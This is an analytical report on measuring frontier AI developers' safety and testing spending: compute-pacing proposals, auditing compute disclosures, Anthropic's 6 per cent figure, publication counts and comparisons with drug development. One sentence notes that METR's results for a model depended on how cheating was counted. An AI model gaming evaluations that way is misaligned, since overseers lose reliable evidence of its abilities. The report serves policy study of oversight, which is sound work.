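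Two proposals from November 2026 draw the boundary by defining capabilities work rather than safety work. Both are meant for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of more powerful models, here by limiting the compute that companies may use for it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to escape it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. When in doubt, they prefer to classify work as capabilities, because wrongly restricting a harmless project undermines a slowdown less than exempting one that speeds up progress. They would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if it proved too hard to judge.

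Counting every doubtful project as capabilities work makes sense for a limit on capabilities, but less sense for measuring safety, because it makes the safety share a low estimate. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, since misclassifying them barely affects the pace of progress. Safety testing may well be one of those activities, so an error too small to matter to a limit on capabilities could be as large as the whole testing budget.

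*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a rule that would avoid most of the need to classify research as safety or capabilities. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the results and nearly all the code, or else donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would fund all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went into capabilities, and could later rise to 25 per cent. Auditors would mainly check that the work had been published, and could allow some of it to stay private.

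The group acknowledges that researchers might avoid experimenting on a company's newest models if publishing the results would reveal how those models work. Publication would also suit testing less well than research. It would spoil benchmarks, and companies should not publish biological instructions or working attacks on unpatched software that a model produced during red-teaming. If auditors let companies withhold all such material, someone would again have to judge whether much of the testing counts as safety.

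### How Dean and Larsen would check a company's figures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for measuring these shares. Under the plan, the company logs its computing jobs, classifies them, publishes the totals, and lets an outside auditor check them.

The company first records every job in a database, with the number of hours it ran and the type of chip it used. For an R&D job, the company also records the owner and links to the job's code and data, any other jobs it started and the AI agent that launched it, if there was one. These links let someone trace a large training run back to the project it was run for. When customers use models, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later went into training. It also keeps the conversation unless an agreement with the customer forbids this.

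Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100. Without this conversion, a company that ran its safety work on old chips and its main training on new ones would overstate its safety share. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This category includes experiments to improve algorithms and the generation of training data. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.

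An imaginary disclosure shows the result. Capabilities R&D takes 64 per cent of all compute and R&D with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4 per cent. Safeguard classifiers take another 4 per cent, serving customers 19, and idle chips 7. The remaining 2 per cent serves customers but produces data that the company then trains on. Depending on the choice of top and bottom, the same disclosure gives several safety shares:

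- Non-capabilities R&D is 4 per cent of all compute.
- It is 5.9 per cent of R&D compute, because the two R&D categories add up to 68 per cent of the total.
- Together with the safeguard classifiers, it is 8 per cent of all compute.

None of these is a figure for spending on testing. Dean and Larsen count evaluations as part of a company's internal use of its models, which they divide between capabilities and safety. A company could publish everything they ask for without disclosing what it spends on testing, unless it added a separate category.

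The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. The company would explain its method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, estimate the error, and describe a random sample of perhaps thirty non-capabilities projects, weighted towards larger ones. Dean and Larsen propose putting the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then moving it to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

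The sample of thirty would be a reasonably good check for large errors. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities belonged elsewhere, the chance that thirty independent draws would all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 55 per cent. Both calculations assume that the published descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise the mistake.

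In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute they can see was used as the company says and that there is no other compute they cannot see. As a step in this direction, Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures that include how it divides its compute.

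Access of this kind matters because outsiders can rarely confirm what developers publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21 per cent from the information released with them. The claims were about matters such as performance and safety rather than spending, about which outsiders usually have even less information.

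### Whether an auditor could confirm a small share

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would withstand a company determined to defeat it. False figures could come from executives, from employees acting without the leadership's knowledge, or from people who stretch the categories without lying outright. They believe that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even against significant attempts to distort the figures. In the blog edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

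The summary gives an error of 6 per cent without saying what it is a percentage of, which matters a great deal when the share is small. In its hypothetical disclosure, non-capabilities R&D takes 4 per cent of compute. If the error is 6 per cent of the company's entire compute, the true figure could be anything from zero to 10 per cent. If it is 6 per cent of capabilities R&D, the error would be 3.8 percentage points, almost as large as the 4 per cent itself. The result would be precise, at between 3.8 and 4.2 per cent, only if the error is 6 per cent of each reported number.

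Either of the two larger errors seems more likely, since the scheme is meant to show how much compute goes into capabilities. An error of six percentage points is tolerable for that purpose. Dean and Larsen discuss a limit of 15 per cent, and a company that actually used 21 per cent would still have cut its capabilities work to about a third of the level in their example. The same error would be too large for checking a figure for testing. If testing takes one to three per cent of R&D compute, that is 0.7 to 2 per cent of all compute in the example, and the error would be three to nine times the amount the auditor wanted to confirm.

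An auditor could do better by checking the safety work directly. There is much less of it than of everything else, so a small team could go through the largest jobs one at a time, read the code and ask what each was for. If the team confirmed the safety spending almost exactly and knew the total to within 6 per cent, a reported share of 3 per cent would mean a true share between 2.8 and 3.2 per cent. Hidden compute would also have a limited effect. If a company concealed a tenth of its total compute, all of it used for capabilities work, a reported share of 3 per cent would mean a true share of 2.7 per cent.

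Mislabelling is the greater danger because the capabilities budget is so much larger. In the example, capabilities R&D uses sixteen times as much compute as non-capabilities R&D, so a company could double its apparent safety research by relabelling one sixteenth of its capabilities work. If testing were 1 per cent of R&D compute, relabelling about one hundredth of the capabilities work would nearly double the reported testing share. To confirm a small share, an auditor has to examine the jobs counted in it and apply a rule for mixed work that the company did not write.

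### What accounting and securities rules require

Accounting rules require many companies to report what they spend on R&D, but neither the American nor the international standard requires them to list safety or testing separately. Under the American standard, ASC 730, companies treat most R&D costs as an expense in the year they incur them and disclose the total. R&D costs here include staff, materials, outside contractors and a reasonable share of overheads. The international standard, IAS 38, also requires companies to disclose the R&D they charge as an expense, but they must record some later development costs as an asset once they can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and likely to bring in money.

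The same activity can therefore lead to different reported R&D totals. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on R&D, including $160 million on testing, but one records $2 billion of development work as an asset. That company might report only about $8 billion of R&D expense for the year, so its testing would appear to be 2 per cent of R&D, against 1.6 per cent at the other.

ASC 730 also affects what counts in the numerator. Its examples of R&D include testing prototypes before production but exclude routine quality testing during commercial production. By analogy, testing a model before release looks like R&D, while repeated checks afterwards look more like an operating cost. If a developer kept testing its released models every week, little of that work might appear in its R&D budget.

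Two recent American rules require companies with publicly traded shares to disclose more about their expenses. One requires them to disclose, for each business segment, the significant expenses that they regularly report to their top decision-maker. Safety spending could qualify, but a company that spent 2 per cent of its R&D budget on it could plausibly say that the amount was not significant. The other, which applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, requires them to show how much of an expense line such as R&D was pay and how much was depreciation, but not what the staff worked on.

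In the United States, companies without publicly traded shares generally do not have to publish accounts. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, but Alphabet's R&D total covers everything from search to self-driving cars.

Companies can disclose more when they offer shares. Denain and Wu got their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai this way, and hoped for similar data from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. But a prospectus can be incomplete. Z.ai's R&D compute figure includes the fees it paid to outside suppliers but not the cost of its own hardware, so using it as the denominator of a safety share would make the result somewhat too high.

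American securities law focuses on material information, meaning information that is important to a reasonable investor. A $100 million testing budget at a company that spends $10 billion is probably too small to be material, though a serious failure of the tests might be. If a company publishes a safety share, a materially false figure can expose it to lawsuits and penalties, and Dean and Larsen want to use this deterrent. It would work better with an agreed definition of safety. Without one, a company could count all of its instruction-following work as safety, explain its method in a footnote, and publish a flattering percentage without saying anything false.

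## What developers disclose and what outsiders estimate

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published a measured figure for the share of its resources that goes to safety. On 17 September 2026 it released three sets of figures: how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12 per cent of the compute for R&D led by AI systems rather than staff.

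### What the 6 per cent counts

Anthropic counted work that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research. This lowers the published safety share, which is a point in its favour, since a company that only wanted a flattering percentage could have counted the mixed work as safety.

Anthropic also left out safeguard classifiers. That makes sense for a share of R&D, because the classifiers run while customers use the models, but they are still a safety cost.

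The 6 per cent covers all safety work and does not list testing separately. For testing to take one to three per cent of R&D compute, it would have to make up between a sixth and a half of the safety work. The disclosure neither supports nor rules out a share of that size. Some testing may fall outside the 6 per cent because, under Anthropic's rule, any tests that engineers also use to judge their progress would count as capabilities work.

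The figure also leaves out the pay of safety researchers and outside experts, so it is not a share of total spending. Safety probably accounts for a larger share of payroll than of computing power.

If AI-driven R&D, with its 12 per cent safety share, is part of the same R&D total, it used at most half of the compute. Otherwise its safety work alone would exceed the 6 per cent for all R&D. If it used a quarter, it accounted for half of all safety compute, and the safety share of the remaining R&D was 4 per cent. AI agents may be taking on safety work faster than other research, perhaps because much of it consists of running and grading tests. Large training runs, which use a great deal of compute and are mostly about capabilities, may also fall outside the AI-driven category, which would raise its safety share.

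### What one week can show

A one-week measurement shows that a company can produce such a figure, and that the share was about 6 per cent at least once. It is a poor guide to the yearly average, because testing and large training runs both come in bursts. If safety work takes 6 per cent of R&D compute for forty weeks and 20 per cent for the twelve weeks before releases, the yearly average is just over 9 per cent, assuming total R&D compute stays constant. If the measured week fell during a burst of testing, the yearly average would be below 6 per cent.

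Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a developer might divide its chips. If R&D compute grew at that rate while safety compute stayed at its July level, the safety share would fall from 6 to 3 per cent by January.

The estimate also rests on rough labels, which Gan notes are only "best-effort labels" for the week. Anthropic chose the week and published the result two months later, so outsiders have to trust that the week was typical. Publishing figures for several consecutive weeks would remove most of that worry.

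The timing of the disclosure bears on Anthropic's motives, because it came days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could matter in a coordinated slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also said it would expect its numbers to shift in such a slowdown. A company that wanted to keep regulators away would have little reason to publish a number that others could turn into a legal minimum. But the first company to publish has a good chance of setting the definitions that a later law adopts.

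### Converting the share into dollars

A rough conversion takes one line:

safety compute spending = total compute spending × share of it used for R&D × 6%

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The second quarter accounted for $5.56 billion of that expense, four times as much as a year earlier. The total comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public.

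The share used for R&D is harder to determine. From the financial statements, Gan calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38 per cent in 2025. At least 73 per cent therefore went to other uses, including research and model development, free users and Anthropic's internal use of its own models. R&D's share could be above 73 per cent if paying customers used less than their maximum, or below it if free users and internal use took a lot. Gan cites an outside estimate that R&D took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

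The table below applies the 6 per cent to three possible R&D shares. Only the second-quarter total comes from the filing, and the two third-quarter totals are assumptions.

| Quarter of 2026 | Total compute spending | Safety compute if R&D took 60% | If R&D took 73% | If R&D took everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $5.56 billion | $200 million | $244 million | $334 million |
| Third, lower assumption | $8 billion | $288 million | $350 million | $480 million |
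| Third, higher assumption | $10 billion | $360 million | $438 million | $600 million |

Only the last column is a ceiling. Multiplying $10 billion by 73 per cent and then by 6 per cent gives about $440 million, which is a reasonable middle estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute in the quarter if it really spent $10 billion, but not a maximum. The true figure could be higher, because at least 73 per cent of the compute went to uses other than paying customers, or lower, because some of that compute was not for R&D.

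The filing's accounts stop at 30 June, so whether it did is uncertain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter, and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. Compute spending would have reached about $8.1 billion if it grew as fast as revenue, or $7.9 billion if it kept doubling every six months. A total near $10 billion is higher than either projection but still possible, because the margin implies about $15 billion of costs on the company's adjusted measure. Even if all $15 billion had gone on R&D compute, 6 per cent of it would be $900 million.

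These sums also apply a July percentage to the second quarter, which assumes that the July week was typical and that the share had not changed much since spring. They assume too that an hour of computing cost as much for safety work as for anything else. If safety researchers used older chips, their work cost less than the table shows. The expense in the filing covers infrastructure as well as compute, and presumably some idle capacity, so it probably overstates what Anthropic paid for the compute it used.

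The amounts in the table cover only compute that Anthropic labelled as safety work. They leave out staff, outside experts, safeguard classifiers and the safety part of mixed projects, so its total safety spending could be higher. They also give little indication of how much testing Anthropic does. Even the lowest second-quarter estimate is more than 400 times the $450,000 cost of running a hard benchmark eight times on each of four checkpoints. Anthropic could be doing a great deal of testing within that sum, or spending nearly all of it on alignment research.

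### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's legal form might lead readers to expect a safety budget in a prospectus, but it does not set a minimum for safety spending. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally has the authority to elect a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake. The board could meet its duty to balance these interests with a safety share of either 2 per cent or 20 per cent.

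Anthropic's way of managing its chips also makes a safety budget harder to produce. Gan quotes the filing's description of compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that works this way has no ready-made figure for safety compute, which may be why Anthropic had to rely on best-effort labels in September. Gan takes the spending totals from the filing and the safety share from the September disclosure.

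The filing describes costs that no safety budget would include. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that its safety measures could keep up, and that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply. Safety work can therefore reduce Anthropic's sales as well as add to its expenses, but readers can't estimate the lost sales without knowing how long the delays lasted.

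After a close reading, Mowshowitz had the impression that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his account, it treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and does not intend to slow down on its own, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company.

This is some evidence that safety spending is partly aimed at lawmakers, since a company with that aim would emphasise safety to governments and returns to investors. But a sincere company could have filed much the same prospectus, because lawyers shape every prospectus, and dwelling on the costs it would accept for safety might lead investors to question the share price. The delayed releases are better evidence of motive, because a company that delays a release gives up revenue whatever it tells investors.

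### What the other developers have published

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published no comparable figure for compute or money. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of its compute concerned planned rather than measured use. Outsiders can estimate the total needed to calculate OpenAI's safety share. Gan cites estimates that R&D accounted for about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. But no one outside OpenAI has a figure for the safety part, and applying Anthropic's 6 per cent would be a guess.

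Commercial secrecy explains some of this silence, but developers do publish sensitive measurements when they see a reason to. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a curve of the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so the curve shows how fast a company's methods are improving. Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that labs rarely share this kind of data. A rival would probably learn more from either curve than from the percentage of a developer's spending that goes to safety.

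No one has required such a percentage either. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies that make AI or chips promised to track what their models can do and how well aligned they are, and to let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. A company could therefore keep every promise in it without calculating a safety share.

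A company may stay silent for reasons other than low spending. Meta and xAI may not have labelled their jobs in a way that would let them answer, and a company that counts mixed work as safety might fear a comparison with one that does not. Still, a developer whose share was clearly above 6 per cent on Anthropic's strict definition could easily have embarrassed a competitor known for safety by publishing it, and none has done so. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that 6 per cent is towards the high end for the industry, but one measurement from one company is not enough to confirm it.

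Other numbers close to Anthropic's 6 per cent do not confirm it, because they are not measurements. Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure allots 5.9 per cent of R&D compute to non-capabilities research, and Gan's model assumes that 5 per cent of all compute goes to safety. Gan lists Anthropic's figure beside that assumption, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Counting people

Outsiders don't have spending figures, so they have counted staff instead. In the March 2026 column on headcounts, Olson suggested that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson also called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" compared with the money going into more powerful systems, but described the underlying staffing figures as a rough estimate.

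If the around 300 people on a long-haul aircraft each cost an employer $1 million a year, which is an assumption, together they would cost $300 million a year, or $75 million a quarter. That is less than half the lowest estimate above for Anthropic's safety compute in the second quarter of 2026. Counting staff can therefore leave out most of what a company spends on safety.

Counting staff by job title also causes errors. An engineer who spends a third of the year running dangerous-capability tests may count as a product engineer, while someone on a safety team may mostly write policy. Outside testers do not appear on a developer's staff list. Headcounts will also become less informative as AI agents take over more of the work, and Anthropic's 12 per cent suggests that this has already begun in safety research. Still, if the estimate in Olson's comparison is even roughly right, few people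 at these companies have safety as their main job, and they would be easy to overrule or reassign.

### Counting publications

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure three developers' priorities from what they publish. The sample was 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

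The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data do not support a firm ranking. Rounding also discards information, since a title with a 45 per cent chance of being about safety counts as zero.

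Readers of a cross-posted version raised more serious problems. One pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because they appear only on a separate alignment blog, which might explain part of the apparent decline. Another observed that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share regardless of how it handles safety for Gemini.

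The same reader objected that frontier developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, while many are willing to publish safety research. This objection applies to every count of this kind. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects in a year, and publishes all the safety projects but only 20 of the capabilities projects. Half of its publications are then about safety, although only a fifth of its projects are. If it later publishes only 5 of the 80 capabilities projects, the safety share of its publications rises to 80 per cent even though its work hasn't changed. Finke thought that successful capabilities research would at least come out after some months, but the reader replied that it mostly does not. A rising safety share at OpenAI could therefore reflect more safety work, more secrecy about other work, or both.

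*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample and again sorted papers with a language model, but by abstract as well as title. It counted 2,157 generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), of which 383, or about 18 per cent, were on safety and reliability. For the universities, the figure was 795 of 6,104, or 13 per cent.

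These totals add up to 8,261, but the study reports 9,439 papers overall. The difference, 1,178, equals the number of safety papers, so either the separate totals leave those papers out or the overall total counts them twice. If the separate totals leave them out, the companies' share falls to about 15 per cent. Strauss and colleagues also calculated shares by dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On that basis, the shares were 16 per cent for the companies and 12 per cent for the universities.

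The companies' safety papers were mostly about aligning models and testing them before release. Only 4 per cent of all their generative AI papers dealt with areas where deployed models could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 per cent of the universities' papers. The companies published six papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and neither they nor the universities published any on addiction. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, because a company has little to gain from publicising research that could hurt its product or be used against it in court.

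Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where developers usually describe their tests for biological, cyber and other dangers. This leaves a large gap in the study as a guide to testing, because a company could double its testing before release and describe all of it in system cards without changing its share in the study. Developers also published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, especially Google DeepMind, which may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

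Both studies provide reasonable evidence that companies publish a good deal on alignment and little on harm from products already in use, but they cannot show whether safety takes 2 per cent or 15 per cent of any developer's research effort.

### Estimates without a source

Two other ranges for safety spending, 5 to 10 per cent and 1 to 8 per cent, appear on wikis written largely by AI systems. Neither seems to come from a company statement, a filing or an outside measurement, so neither deserves any weight.

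*Frontier Lab Cost Structure* estimates Google DeepMind's budget at about $5 billion to $8 billion in 2024 and $8 billion to $12 billion in 2025. Alphabet does not publish that budget separately, so the figures are less certain than the page's neat tables make them look. Taking 5 to 10 per cent of the 2025 estimate would give safety spending of $400 million to $1.2 billion, but both the budget and the percentage are guesses.

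### The figures side by side

The table lists the figures with an identifiable source. Only the first two are measured safety shares, and both come from the same company in the same week.

| Figure | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Period | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Compute for safety work, without mixed work or safeguard classifiers | Compute for AI R&D | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Company's own labels; it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures |
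| About 12% | Compute for safety work within AI-driven R&D | Compute for AI-driven R&D | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic | As above |
| At least 73% (not a safety share) | Compute spending on everything except paying customers | All compute spending | January–June 2026 | Gan | Derived from the accounts in Anthropic's filing |
| About 15–18% | Company papers on safety and reliability | Company papers on generative AI | January 2020–March 2025 | Strauss and colleagues | Published counts, but the totals are inconsistent |
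| Trends only | Titles that a model classed as safety | Blog posts and papers from three developers | 2016–2025 | Finke | Code and classifications are public |
| About one planeload of people | Safety staff | None | March 2026 | Olson | Rough estimate |
| No figure | – | – | To December 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Nothing to check |

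## Whether one to three per cent is a lot or a little

Suppose a frontier developer spends 2 per cent of its R&D budget on safety testing. Critics who call that too little usually reason that AI could do enormous harm, that more testing would reduce the danger, and that a low percentage means little testing. Each step is disputable.

The case that AI could cause enormous harm rests largely on expert opinion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. But nobody has a track record of forecasting such an event, and the true risk could be far lower. Even if the potential harm is very large, more spending is justified only if it reduces that harm.

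More testing can provide more confidence. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, applies a statistical rule from medicine. If 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model all fail, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. After only thirty failed attempts, they can rule out only success rates above about one in ten. At the essay's figure of $1 million each, 3,000 well-funded attempts would cost $3 billion.

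But a test can only reveal a danger, and the developer then has to fix the model or hold it back. Extra tests achieve little if the company would release the model anyway, or if the problem is the test method. For example, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating.

The last step fails on arithmetic. Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled in a year, as Gan notes. Suppose another company's R&D budget grows at that rate while its spending on safety testing doubles every year:

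| Year | R&D budget | Safety testing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $60 million | 3% |
| 2 | $8 billion | $120 million | 1.5% |
| 3 | $32 billion | $240 million | 0.75% |

The company does four times as much testing in the third year as in the first, at constant prices, but testing's share of R&D spending has fallen by three quarters. If the company then halved its R&D spending and did the same amount of testing, the share would double.

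A training run that costs four times as much does not need four times as many biologists to test the result. But a more capable model does cost more to test thoroughly, so a falling share could still be a warning. Whether $240 million is enough in the third year depends on which dangers the company tested for and how thoroughly it looked for them.

### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear power

Critics often compare AI with industries where mistakes kill people. In the essay, the physician claims that safety testing and quality assurance account for 50 to 90 per cent of the cost of developing a drug, compared with "low single-digit percentages" at AI companies. The physician attributes the AI figure to unnamed industry insiders.

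The drug figure depends on a very broad definition of safety. For a drug that costs $1 billion to develop, the essay allots $330 million to failed candidates, $225 million to laboratory and animal work, and $335 million to clinical trials. Together these make up 89 per cent of the total, but much of that money is spent finding out whether the drug works. American law has required proof of both safety and efficacy since 1962, as Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) note in *Need for NAMs*, a review of why drugs fail.

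Most drug candidates also fail for reasons other than safety. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* cites an analysis of 174 drug failures between 2013 and 2015 for which companies gave a reason. Lack of efficacy accounted for 52 per cent and safety for 24 per cent. If the same proportion applied to the essay's example, only about $80 million of the $330 million would be the cost of unsafe drugs.

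*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) is a better source for the costs. It uses the prices in thousands of clinical trial contracts to estimate that developing one successful drug costs $172.7 million on average, or $515.8 million including failed candidates. Adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere brings the total to $879.3 million.

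Phase 1 of human trials usually gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find out what dose the body tolerates and what the side effects are. Phase 3 tests whether the drug benefits patients, but its trials are larger and longer, so they also "provide most of the safety data", according to *Step 3*, a guide from the FDA, the American drug regulator. Phase 3 costs $89.3 million of the $172.7 million, so about half the money can't be counted cleanly as spending on either safety or efficacy.

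The table applies four definitions of safety testing to the figures from Sertkaya and colleagues. The phase 1 amounts that include failures are calculated from the success rates in the same study.

| What counts as safety testing | Share of the cost of a successful drug | Share including failed candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 only | 4% | 11% |
| Phase 1 plus laboratory and animal work | 11% | 38% |
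| All laboratory, animal and human studies before approval | 75% | 88% |
| The same plus studies after approval | 98% | 95% |

The essay's upper figure is therefore about right for all testing, but far too high for tests done mainly for safety. Even the second row overstates spending on safety tests, because laboratory and animal work also includes tests of efficacy. Sertkaya and colleagues had little direct data on that stage, so they estimated its cost from a ratio in an earlier study.

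An AI developer that counted as broadly could report a very high share too. Epoch AI estimates that about nine tenths of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, including experiments to test whether ideas work. The fairest comparison for one to three per cent on safety testing is probably somewhere between the first two rows of the table. On that basis, drug companies spend a larger share than AI developers supposedly do, but the gap is much smaller than the essay suggests.

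Some of the remaining gap reflects differences in production costs. A drug candidate is cheap to make in small batches but expensive to test on hundreds of patients, while a frontier model is expensive to train and often cheap to test. Drug companies would therefore spend a larger share of their money on testing than AI developers even if both were equally careful.

The essay's own figures for aircraft count against its conclusion. It estimates that a new passenger aircraft costs at least $10 billion to develop and that testing and certification cost hundreds of millions, which would be less than a tenth of the development cost. It also suggests that testing and quality assurance cost about as much as manufacturing, but describes this as the result of a brief investigation.

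Aircraft accounts make it hard to calculate testing's precise share of the budget. Virginia Tech's *Cost Considerations* (2024), a set of engineering lecture slides, puts designing, building and flight-testing the first two to ten aircraft into a single category. Zhang's *Research on the Experimental Cost Estimation Model*, a paper from the Chinese manufacturer COMAC, calls test costs an important part of development costs. Figures exist for single items, but they can't be used to work out a share of the whole budget. For example, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 1992 that differences between European and American certification of the MD-11 airliner had cost its maker $21 million, by the company's own account.

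Nuclear power is an even worse comparison, because much of what makes a reactor safe is part of the plant, such as the containment building and the backup cooling systems. A reactor with a small testing budget and excellent backup cooling could be safer than one with a large testing budget and poor backup cooling. At an AI company, the closest equivalent to spending on these systems is spending on safeguards and security.

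### How much a country should spend

Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much income a society should give up to reduce the chance that it kills everyone. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

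Spending is at its best level when the last dollar spent on reducing the risk is worth as much as a dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of an average American's consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. Jones treats this as a low estimate.

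In the full model, effectiveness depends on how much society has already spent:

risk = unavoidable risk + removable risk × e^(−a × spending)

The number *a* sets how quickly spending reduces the risk, and each further dollar removes less of it. Jones's baseline assumes that the risk without any spending is 1 per cent, that it arrives after ten years, and that money can remove at most half of it. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, and that people care only about those already alive. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

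Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Baseline | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1%: spend 15.8% of GDP | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50%: 15.8% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP | 50%: 15.8% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million: 15.8% | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
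| Years until the risk arrives | 10: 15.8% | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share would rise to 29.5 per cent.

The row on effectiveness matters most for testing. Society should spend less than in the baseline if spending works badly, because the money achieves little, but also if it works very well, because a smaller amount achieves most of the benefit.

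All the results in the table are large, but the best amount can also be zero. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when the following product is below one:

effectiveness of a year's GDP × years × value of the removable risk

In the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of a year's GDP, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and society should spend nothing. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of runs and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent.

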